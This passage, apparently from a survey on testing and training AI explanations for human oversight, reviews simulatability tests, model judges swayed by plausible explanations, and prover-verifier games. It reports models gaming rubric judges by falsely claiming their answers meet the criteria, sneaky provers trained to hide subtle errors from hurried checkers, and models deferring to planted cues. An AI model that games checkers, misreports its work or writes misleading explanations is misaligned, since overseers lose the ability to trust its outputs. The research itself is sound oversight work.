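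The researchers recommend the following for anyone who uses such tests:

- Include extra cases where the model being explained is wrong.
- Add a baseline that only leaks the label, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, report each one's results separately, and favour the more capable ones.
- Run enough random seeds for stable estimates, and report effect sizes as well as statistical significance.
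- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't solve from what it already knows.

Using several simulators helps less than one might expect, because three of the four agreed with one another on about 85% of predictions, possibly because they were all solving the task in the same way. None of the simulators had more than 15 billion parameters or used step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at predicting correctly without one.

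### Withholding the explanation of the tested answer

ALMANACS deals with these problems through the questions it asks and what it shows the predictor. It asks yes/no questions with no objectively correct answer, on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, so the predictor can't do well just by solving the task. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. The test questions combine the phrases in new ways and include some phrases that never appear in the training questions.

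The predictor, GPT-4, gets the ten training questions most similar to the new one, along with the model's answers and the explanations of those answers. It never sees an explanation of the answer it has to predict. A statement that the model said yes to one question doesn't help GPT-4 predict the next answer, so an explanation has to convey something that applies to new questions to score well.

Mills and colleagues tested whether the explanation methods had failed to beat the control because GPT-4 could not use explanations, and found that it could use good ones. They replaced the language model being explained with a simple formula and wrote explanations that they knew to be informative. Without an explanation, GPT-4's prediction error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.54. A vague description of which phrases mattered most reduced it to 0.30, and a list of the formula's weights and the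 scores of the training phrases reduced it to 0.16.

This check also suggests how a model might exploit the test. The most effective explanation was a list of numbers, which GPT-4 can use more easily than a busy physician can. Mills and colleagues mention the extreme case, an "explanation" that copies all of the model's weights and so allows perfect prediction with almost no understanding. Withholding explanations prevents a model from leaking individual answers, but training could still favour text that only another model can use.

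### When the test-taker gives approval

A language model can also make the decision in the overseer's place, by judging whether an answer is right. This is closer to what the physician does at the hospital, but the explanation can then persuade the model to accept the answer it is judging. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They asked 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct. The images included medical scans and charts. Only the explanation changed between conditions.

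| | No explanation | Plain justification | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (false positive rate) | 57.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| Right answers accepted | 76.7% | 87.4% | 88.3% |

The explanations made the judges readier to accept any answer. To separate this from the ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

discriminability: d′ = z(W) − z(R)

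criterion: c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)]

W is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, R is the share of right answers it rejects, and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A higher d′ means the judge separates right from wrong better, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. Plain justifications lowered c by 0.39 on average and chains of thought by 0.45, while d′ showed no clear change.

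The judges also accepted more right answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hides the effect. Whether this trade is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. With the hospital's made-up stakes, where a harmful approval loses 20 times what a good one gains, an overseer who behaved like the average judge would lose about 0.46 per decision without explanations and 0.62 with plain justifications.

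The content of the explanation seems to drive the effect. Generic text that didn't support the answer made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made them much stricter. Even on easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, deliberately persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations swayed Luna on a second dataset.

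Instructions to the judge helped somewhat. Telling it to decide conservatively raised the rate at which it rejected wrong answers by a quarter on average, and having it answer the question first raised the rate by 13%. But the results varied a lot between judges, with the conservative instruction raising the rate by 22.7 points for one and lowering it by one point for another.

Cai and colleagues didn't train any model against these judges. If developers used the judges' acceptance as the reward, training would favour plausible arguments for the model's answer, whether or not the answer was right. Those arguments might not look manipulative, since explanations built on 41 persuasion techniques worked no better on average than plain justifications.

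A model trained against a model judge can learn tactics much cruder than plausible argument, such as telling the judge that its answer is correct. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer science questions, and another model, Qwen3-32B, marked the answers against a rubric. In one method, the student model first imitated complete answers from a stronger teacher that had seen the rubric, then was trained by reinforcement learning on the judge's marks. After 600 steps, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of the student's answers for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

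One model answered a question asking for a derivation in statistical physics by writing that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, covered the full derivation and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks, although the answer contained no derivation. A rival model wrote out formulas and got 0.648. When the researchers had the same judge re-mark the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone, the first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

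The rival model first learned by writing its own answers while the teacher guided its choice of each next word, and then went through the same reinforcement learning. The search flagged 1.7% of its answers, and re-marking those lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the researchers re-marked only flagged answers, so the score could hardly have fallen further, and the search may have missed other tricks. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, had to quote supporting text for criteria about content. It still scored the rival method higher on these science questions, but by only 0.053 for the smaller model size and 0.014 for the larger.

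Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers already contained some claims of compliance because the teacher was told to maximise the rubric score. The student copied these claims, and reinforcement learning then made them more common because the judge rewarded them. If so, the judge's weakness did harm only once the model had learned a way to exploit it. Fixing that one weakness may not be enough, because in a separate run where the teacher had no such instruction, the model learned to write outlines of answers and the judge gave credit for the missing content.

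A test that makes the reader answer questions is less vulnerable to this trick, because claiming to have explained something doesn't help the reader answer questions about it. But such a test rewards explanations that leak the answers, while grading with a rubric gives them no particular advantage.

### How well models agree with people

GPT-4 agreed well with Chen and colleagues' annotators, but other comparisons found weaker agreement between models and people. Three of the researchers behind LAS did the simulator's task themselves on 600 items. Their judgements of whether an explanation leaked the answer correlated with the model's at 0.53, and their item-level scores correlated at only 0.29.

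Of the 214 explanations that the model classed as non-leaking, the human readers found that 87 gave away the answer. A penalty based on the model's judgement would miss those 87, and a writer trained to avoid the penalty could learn to leak in ways that people notice and the simulator doesn't. Of the 159 explanations that helped the model predict an answer, only 50 helped the human readers. Mostly the explanations made no difference, for instance because the humans could already predict the answer from the question. The score also depended on the choice of simulator. Replacing T5 with RoBERTa-Large changed the LAS of human-written explanations on SNLI from 4.3 to −1.1.

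Asking people to rate explanations wouldn't have solved the problem. Hase and colleagues found that crowd workers' ratings didn't correlate with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the answer could be guessed from the explanation alone, so training on the ratings would probably have encouraged leakage.

On ALMANACS, people and GPT-4 broadly agreed that no explanation method clearly beat the control. Agreement that nothing worked is little evidence of whether they would pick the same explanation when one did work. GPT-4 also predicted better than the people on almost every topic, which can hide real benefits. On hiring decisions, some kinds of explanation helped people, while GPT-4 did equally well without them. If the reward were GPT-4's gain, a model would get no reward for those explanations, even though an overseer needs that kind.

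All of these comparisons used explanations that nobody had trained against the test-taker, so the agreement may not hold after such training. Switching to another automatic measure may reveal the problem, because gains on one measure often don't carry over to another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports experiments that trained models to make their chains of thought score better on one measure of faithfulness (how well the reasoning reflects what produced the answer), but scores on other measures did not consistently improve.

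## Does training an AI against a weaker checker make its explanations clearer?

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) rewarded a large model for writing maths solutions that a much smaller model could check, then tested the result on people. They wanted to know whether this training would improve legibility, meaning how easily a reader can check an output and spot its errors. A legibility test is closer to the physician's task than a quiz is, because the reader has to accept or reject the model's answer.

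### The prover and the verifier

The method comes from the study of interactive proofs in computer science. A powerful but untrusted party, the prover, argues that a statement is true. A weaker but trusted party, the verifier, decides whether to believe it. The verifier may be unable to find a proof but still able to check one, much as it is easier to check a finished sudoku than to solve it. A good verifier has two properties:

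- Completeness: if the statement is true, some prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier.

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, set up this kind of training as a game between two neural networks, a prover and a verifier. The verifier is rewarded for giving the right yes/no answer, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. Their rewards therefore align when the right answer is "yes", but the prover is an adversary when it is "no".

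Whether the game produces honest proofs depends on who commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn whatever the prover's messages reveal about the right answer and use it to reject false claims. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, an outcome Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". If the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, the prover has to meet a fixed standard, and the verifier does best with a standard that only true claims can meet.

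Anil and colleagues prove that in the verifier-first game, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the verifier picks its best strategy knowing that the prover will respond as well as it can. If both players choose their strategies at the same time, a complete and sound verifier is still an equilibrium, but so is a useless outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover.

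The researchers tried the game on toy tasks, including one where the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in a 10 × 10 image. It could look at only part of the image, so the prover sent it coordinates. A verifier can do well in training by relying on some giveaway in the prover's messages, so they tested it more harshly. They froze the verifier, then either kept training the prover or optimised the messages directly to get a "yes". The verifier from the game caught all or nearly all of the false claims, while one trained with a purely cooperative prover caught none.

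The cooperative case resembles many of the automatic tests in the previous section. For instance, Hase and colleagues' simulator learned from explanations that no one had designed to mislead it. A test-taker trained this way may work well for evaluation but have no defence against an AI whose training rewards it for exploiting the test-taker's weaknesses.

### A theorem with demanding assumptions

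Kirchner and colleagues extended the game from yes/no claims to full written solutions. Given a problem x, the prover writes a solution z, and the verifier gives a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1 for how likely the solution is to be correct. One model plays two provers, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover h should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover s should write wrong ones that do. The two properties become:

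completeness: for every x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1

soundness: for every possible s and every x, if s(x) is wrong, then v(x, s(x)) = 0

The prover's reward has to meet two conditions. A solution that fits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one) must always earn more than one that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, a higher verifier score must earn more. Kirchner and colleagues prove that, with such a reward, the verifier-first game is in equilibrium exactly when both properties hold.

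The proof assumes that the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, but real language models choose their words partly at random and can represent only some functions. The proof also assumes that the verifier makes no errors at equilibrium, which is a strong assumption about a model chosen because it is weak. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that training neural networks is not guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

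Anil and colleagues' theorem depends on its assumptions too. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) relaxed its restrictions on the players' strategies and found a problem that has a valid proof system, but for which an equilibrium of the game need not be valid and a valid system need not be an equilibrium. The theorems help explain why the game has a sneaky role and why the verifier goes first. They don't show that a trained model's solutions will be easy to check, and they don't cover human readers.

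### How the training works

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems with known numerical answers, and added about 100,000 synthetic ones so that they wouldn't run out. Half of the problems were for training the verifier and half for training the prover. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and both had already had some light training on maths text, including derivations written by people. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the computing power that the prover had used in its initial training. Each round went as follows:

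1. The researchers collected solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. They trained a verifier to score the correct solutions to a problem above the wrong ones.
3. They trained a prover by reinforcement learning to do well against this verifier. A prompt assigned it the helpful or the sneaky role at random, and the sneaky prompt asked for a subtle flaw that changed the answer.
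4. They added the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

Both models started each round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changed. A trick that fooled one verifier would tend to fail against the next, which was trained on examples of it marked as wrong.

The researchers tried three rewards for the prover. Here V is the verifier's score, which in practice could be any number, and V′ is V minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role.

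signed relative convincingness: V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role; −V′ if V′ > 0 and it doesn't; −1 if V′ ≤ 0

correctness-gated convincingness: V if the solution fits the role; −2 if it doesn't

verifier score only: V

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem. With these made-up scores, which average zero, the rewards would be:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed | Gated | Score only |
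|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

Under the gated reward, any correct solution earns more than any wrong one. The signed reward puts convincing the verifier ahead of correctness. A correct solution that scores below average earns −1, less than a slightly convincing wrong solution earns, although a very convincing wrong solution earns the least. The score-only reward does not depend on correctness.

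Of the three rewards, only the gated one meets the theorem's conditions, but the signed reward worked better. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that under the gated reward, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell correct solutions from wrong ones by style without learning to find errors. To check this, they trained a very small model to predict which prover had written a solution. Under the signed reward, the small model was almost always right by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. Under the gated reward, the provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout. The researchers didn't test the gated reward's solutions on people.

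### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model only to get the right answer, as a comparison. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its title. It has a verifier model try to derive the answer from the question and the written reasoning.

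Kirchner and colleagues then collected nearly 16,000 judgements from 75 people on whether the various models' solutions were correct. The raters had 45 seconds for each solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each model. According to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where an overseer is most needed.

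Training with the signed reward avoided this. Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as those the original model wrote before any reinforcement learning. The training therefore kept solutions clear while the model improved, but didn't make them clearer than at the start, when the model wrote in a style it had learned partly from people.

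In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task is to find the father's age. The original model multiplied twice and gave the answer, 45. After five rounds of training, the model restated Aliya's age, then said what each quantity was before calculating it. The later solution is longer, but a hurried reader can check it line by line.

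The helpful prover's explanations were more legible, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the model trained for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively. The accuracy a model gives up to be easy to check is called the legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility. Their model had to solve the problem and explain its solution in the same text, so making its reasoning more readable could also make that reasoning less effective. The comparison also depends on when training stops. The model trained for correctness was more legible earlier in training, when it was less accurate, but the researchers knew of no principled way to choose a stopping point.

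The human study is good evidence that training against a small model can help people too. Its main weakness is that it covered only one easy dataset with fairly standard solutions. It also tested only whether people could judge a solution, not whether the solution describes how the model found its answer. Other researchers use "legibility" to mean different things. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several definitions, including whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether the text contains meaningless passages. A solution might do well on one measure and badly on another. For instance, each step may make sense to a reader even though the text skips a step that only a strong model could fill in.

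### How weak the checker can be

The choice of verifier matters a great deal. Kirchner and colleagues varied its size, measured by the computing power used in its initial training:

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, with weak provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Similar, stable training |
| Equal | Accurate provers with poor legibility, and a verifier that didn't become more robust |

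With the smallest verifier, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with repeated promises to introduce "useful notations" and "useful concepts", then calculated a sum in dollars. A verifier that can't follow the mathematics may still give high scores to text that sounds mathematical.

The reason a verifier as large as the prover fails is less obvious. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They also say poorly chosen training settings might explain the failures at both extremes.

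Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers attacked each verifier with new provers trained only to be sneaky. After the first round, none of these attacks beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable until the fifth round.

These results complicate the idea of using a small model in place of a person. A developer can try several sizes of verifier and keep the one that works, but can't change how capable the physician is. If AI systems keep improving while people don't, the gap in ability between the prover and its human reader will grow. The experiments show that the game can fail when the gap between the prover and a model verifier is too large, but they don't show how large the gap can be when the verifier is a person.

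### Rewarding only the verifier's approval

The most important comparison for training on comprehension tests is the one that used only the verifier's score as the reward. The signed and gated rewards both use the known answer to every training problem. A hospital's developers who rewarded their model whenever a simulated physician approved its proposals would be using something much closer to the score-only reward. Rewarding human approval has the same basic form.

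Kirchner and colleagues call this arm "iterative goodharting". The prover had no assigned role and learned only to raise its score. The researchers stopped each round when fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. By then it had found ways to get wrong solutions past the verifier, much as Gao and colleagues' models had done with their proxy. The researchers then added correct and wrong solutions from throughout the round to the verifier's training data and began again. Although the prover's reward did not depend on correctness, the verifier was still trained on known answers and on new tricks in every round, two advantages that most simulated readers would lack.

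The verifiers became more robust. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, and verifiers between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's size benefited most. The verifiers also got better at picking a correct solution from a mixed set, but they became more resistant to provers trained with the other two rewards only in some cases.

People did not become significantly better at judging the solutions over the three rounds tested. Kirchner and colleagues conclude that they lack evidence that this training improves legibility for people. If the result holds, rewarding a model for satisfying a checker isn't enough to make its solutions clearer, even when the checker keeps improving. The benefit of the main method would have to come from either the use of correct answers in the reward or the deliberate practice at writing convincing errors, both of which the score-only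 reward left out.

However, this human test was a small pilot, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that its design was flawed. Its ten raters had a minute per solution and worked through the rounds in order over about a month. They may have improved with practice, which would tend to make later rounds look more legible than they were, or become tired, which would do the opposite. Either could have hidden a real change. The pilot also used a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size. At that size, this kind of training improved the verifier relatively little, and its robustness declined at one point. A larger verifier might have given a better result.

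The pilot also can't be compared directly with the main study, which had more raters, a shorter time limit and a random order. Nobody showed the same people solutions produced under the signed and score-only rewards in the same conditions. A fairly cheap study could do this, and it would show whether a checker's approval can improve explanations when the reward doesn't use correct answers.

The same pilot tested the sneaky prover. In early rounds, its convincing solutions could be absurd. One solution to a problem about how many glasses of lemonade were left speculated about the seller's relatives. Later errors tended to be subtler. One solution got the age of Shawna's father wrong only because it multiplied Aliya's age by five, instead of three, to find Shawna's. People's accuracy at judging these solutions fell over the rounds. The pilot's flaws apply here too, since tiredness alone could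 produce such a decline. But GPT-4's ratings, which didn't depend on the human raters, also indicated that the errors were becoming more isolated. The average quality of the parts of a wrong solution rose, while the worst part stayed very poor.

The method therefore also produces a model that is good at writing errors that hurried people miss. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using this model to train other models to find flaws. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such games, which train a powerful model partly to mislead a weaker one, could also teach the powerful model to manipulate people.

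### Separating the solution from its explanation

Kirchner and colleagues proposed reducing the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They first trained a solver only for correctness, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. In its "faithful" role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue for a different one.

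The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems in grade-school maths, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain | 22.3% |

Accuracy hardly fell, but this follows almost directly from the design, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Whether the translations were easier to check matters more, and Kim and Lee did not test them on people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first.

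The 22.3% figure probably overstates the benefit of separation. Kim and Lee note that the single model in their comparison could not reason before writing its proof, which may have caused much of its loss. A fairer comparison would let that model reason privately first and apply the legibility reward only to the proof.

Separation also creates a problem when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, because the faithful translator has to keep the wrong answer. In the theoretical version of the game, it also has to make that answer convincing, which is the sneaky translator's aim too. In training, Kim and Lee tried to discourage this by penalising convincing translations of wrong answers. But a translation with a below-average verifier score earned a flat −2, while the penalty for an above-average one could not exceed about 1.7 with four translations per problem. The reward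 therefore still favoured a somewhat convincing defence of a wrong answer over an unconvincing one.

"Faithful" here refers only to the final answer, so the translator can invent a different argument for it. That is acceptable in mathematics if the new argument is a valid proof, but less acceptable in a hospital, where the physician may need to know that the model relied on a feature of the scan unrelated to the disease.

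### Checking computer code

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to extend their method to code and harder maths. Hammond and Adam-Day ran a similar experiment with code, but they measured how well the verifier judged the code, not how readable the explanations were. They took programming problems that each had two human-written solutions and inserted a subtle bug into one solution in each pair. A GPT-4o prover discussed a program with a GPT-4o-mini verifier, which then decided whether the program was correct. The researchers trained both models over eight rounds, each time on all the exchanges so far.

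Every version of the game tested made the verifier modestly more accurate than one that had trained alone. The largest gains, about 11%, came from two versions in which the verifier could question one or two provers over several turns. These versions also reduced the number of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. Such repeated failures matter because a prover could learn to rely on them.

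Part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs, because the training kept only the exchanges where its verdict was right. When the researchers sometimes substituted the correct verdict during training, that verifier's average accuracy rose substantially. The averages for the games changed little, though all versions of the game became better at avoiding repeated failures.

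Hammond and Adam-Day also cite a 2024 question-answering study by Arnesen and colleagues, which fits the disappointing result for the score-only reward. In that study, training two models to debate each other made the judge more accurate, but training a single model to argue for its answer did not.

### Asking questions over several rounds

A physician can also ask the model questions, which the readers in Kirchner and colleagues' study could not. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, studied when this makes it safe for a person to accept a claim. In their September 2026 model, the person runs a series of small checks, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once enough have passed. If every check is equally reliable, then after n checks:

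chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a · c)ⁿ

Here q is the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, c is the chance that the person carries out a check correctly, and a is the chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail.

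In an example with assumed error rates, a person checks whether a matrix product is correct. If they multiply the matrices again, they have up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product, because they may make a mistake. Five quick randomised tests with the same total effort reduce this to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. Random checks are much less practical when each one covers little. If a reviewer checked a schedule with 100 requirements by picking one at random each time, and performed 90% of the checks correctly, they would need more than 300 checks to reduce the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%.

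Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, though without these formal checks. The simulations involved no people, and neither model was trained during them. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and had to defend wrong ones. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs (6.1%). When the researchers also told the prover that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed the prover to keep up a convincing defence, the verifier accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

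These rates measure how well the verifier resisted a model instructed to deceive, not one trained against it for thousands of steps, as Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers were. In separate runs where the prover tried to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong initial answers (14.9%) unchanged. Honest mistakes may have been harder to catch because they fell on questions that both models found difficult. Haiku also accepted only 67% of the correct initial answers unchanged, so some of its caution was directed at right answers.

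On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's acceptance was no longer a useful sign that an answer was correct. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the correct ones. GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier did better on the same questions, with Gemini accepting 37% of wrong answers and 73% of correct ones unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

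## Does rewarding an AI for being predictable make its explanations more truthful?

Kirchner and colleagues' most successful reward required the correct answer to every training problem, but a hospital's developers often won't know whether a biopsy was the right decision. A prediction test doesn't require correct answers, because developers can check a reader's prediction by running the model on the altered question. This makes predictability easy to reward, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are any good.

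An explanation is truthful here if the factors it names actually drive the model's behaviour. Prediction tests check this only indirectly. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes them as measuring how useful an explanation is for reproducing the model's behaviour, which is different from how faithful it is to the model's internal workings. An explanation could lead readers to the right prediction while describing reasoning the model never used.

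### How Counterfactual Simulation Training works

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for writing chains of thought from which another model could predict their answers. Their method, CST, has five steps:

1. The researchers make pairs of questions. In the cue version, the first question contains a planted hint, such as the user's opinion or a comment marking one option as correct, and the second question is the same without the hint. In the generic version, a language model writes a related second question, for example by changing "most" to "least".
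2. The model answers both questions, reasoning before each answer.
3. A simulator reads the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts the model's answer to the second. It also makes a prediction without the reasoning, as a baseline.
4. If the reasoning led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, keeping the same answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
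5. The researchers train the model to write the reasoning that worked and to avoid the reasoning that failed. They then return to step 2, for up to six rounds.

One test question came from a woman who ate the last doughnut after her husband had said he was saving it. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable, and the researchers added a line saying she thinks the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion, called the act rude but minor, and answered no, presenting this as its own judgment. After training, it argued that the act was inconsiderate and said it would answer yes. It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no. From this explanation, a simulator can predict that the model would have answered yes if she had not given her opinion.

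The model still defers to the user because CST rewards it for admitting an influence, whether or not the influence is a good one. The admission is still useful. In a physics question about the Sun's pull on Mars, a planted comment marked the wrong option as correct. Before training, the model gave that option. After training, it worked out the right answer, said the comment seemed wrong, and followed it anyway. A physician who read similar reasoning would know which conclusion to ignore.

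In step 5, the researchers minimise this loss:

loss = −R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λ · R · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

Here x is the first question, r⁺ is reasoning that led the simulator to the right prediction, r⁻ is reasoning that misled it, and y⁺ and y⁻ are the answers that go with them. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to write the good reasoning, and the second as it becomes less likely to write the bad. λ, which sets the balance between the two, is 0.4. (The full formula adds a tiny constant inside the second logarithm to keep it from blowing up.)

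R is a weight that depends on the baseline from step 3. It is 5 when the reasoning changed the simulator's prediction from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, and lower when the simulator would have made the same prediction from the answer alone. The researchers also keep training the model on its own responses to many of the second questions, to keep its behaviour on them stable.

### Large gains on planted cues and small ones elsewhere

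Planted cues leave most answers unchanged. On questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, the training cues flipped gpt-oss-120b's answer 35% of the time on average, and the cues kept for testing 16%. A simulator could be right in most cases by always predicting that the cue made no difference. Hase and Potts therefore score it with a measure that gives no credit for this:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

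Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator correctly identifies. A false alarm is a wrong prediction that the cue changed the answer. A simulator that always or never predicts an influence scores 0.

With gpt-oss-120b, CST raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions, and by about 35 on MMLU. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. The baseline simulator, which was given only the answers, did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. The improvement also extended to cues that weren't in the model's training. A smaller model trained on MMLU improved from 25% to 72% on questions from medical board exams.

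Prompting Qwen3-235B with a detailed description of the test raised its score by 11 points, compared with 36 points from training. The improvement from prompting alone suggests that models already have some ability to report what influenced them.

Gains on the generic pairs were far smaller, at about 2 points of simulator accuracy. The researchers had tried to pick second questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed, so that the simulator couldn't do well by solving the problem itself. Even so, the reasoning added little. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI, and from 1.5 to 3 on a set of questions about justice. In two of the main experiment's eight comparisons, one on everyday ethics and one on law, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become more consistent, and the reasoning contributed nothing extra. The generic version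 produced no gain on MMLU.

The figures of 35 and 2 points come from different measures, so they exaggerate the contrast somewhat. But the contrast still matters, because a real overseer seldom knows in advance which feature of the input to worry about. Training on one kind of pair also didn't help with the other. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats this as evidence that results with planted hints may overstate how well such methods work in general.

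A variation by Hase and Potts suggests one reason for the difference. They moved the cue to the second question, so the model had to describe in advance how it would react to a hint it hadn't seen. The model guessed which hint to write about. It might discuss a comment marking the correct answer when the second question contained a professor's opinion, in which case its reasoning didn't help the simulator. A generic second question can differ from the first in almost any way, so the relevant facts are just as hard to anticipate.

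Training also worked poorly for cues that argue against an option, such as a comment calling it incorrect. Training Qwen3-235B directly on these cues raised its score on new questions only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an option. The model fitted its training examples perfectly, but it had apparently learned what to write about those examples without learning to tell whether such a cue had changed its answer to a new question. Hase and Potts point to language models' long-standing trouble with negation.

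### What the rewriting contributes

Much of the method's effect came from the rewriting in step 4. Hase and Potts compared the method with pure reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight chains of thought per question with no rewriting. Both methods used the simulator's predictions to judge the reasoning.

| | With rewriting | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a score of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
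| Score on unseen cues | 81% | About 67% |
| Average length of reasoning (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

The comparison favored reinforcement learning, which did very badly with most of the other simulators the researchers tried. The extra length is a mild case of a model exploiting a correlation. Longer reasoning tended to be more predictive, so training reinforced length, although the rewritten reasoning shows the extra words weren't needed.

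The rewriting succeeded partly because the rewriter had information that the model didn't have when it answered. The rewriter saw the model's answers to both questions, so it knew whether the cue had mattered. It also had a script for cases where the cue had changed the answer. It was to argue strongly for the answer the model gave without the cue, say that the cue was changing its mind, and then give the other answer. The response about the doughnut follows this script closely.

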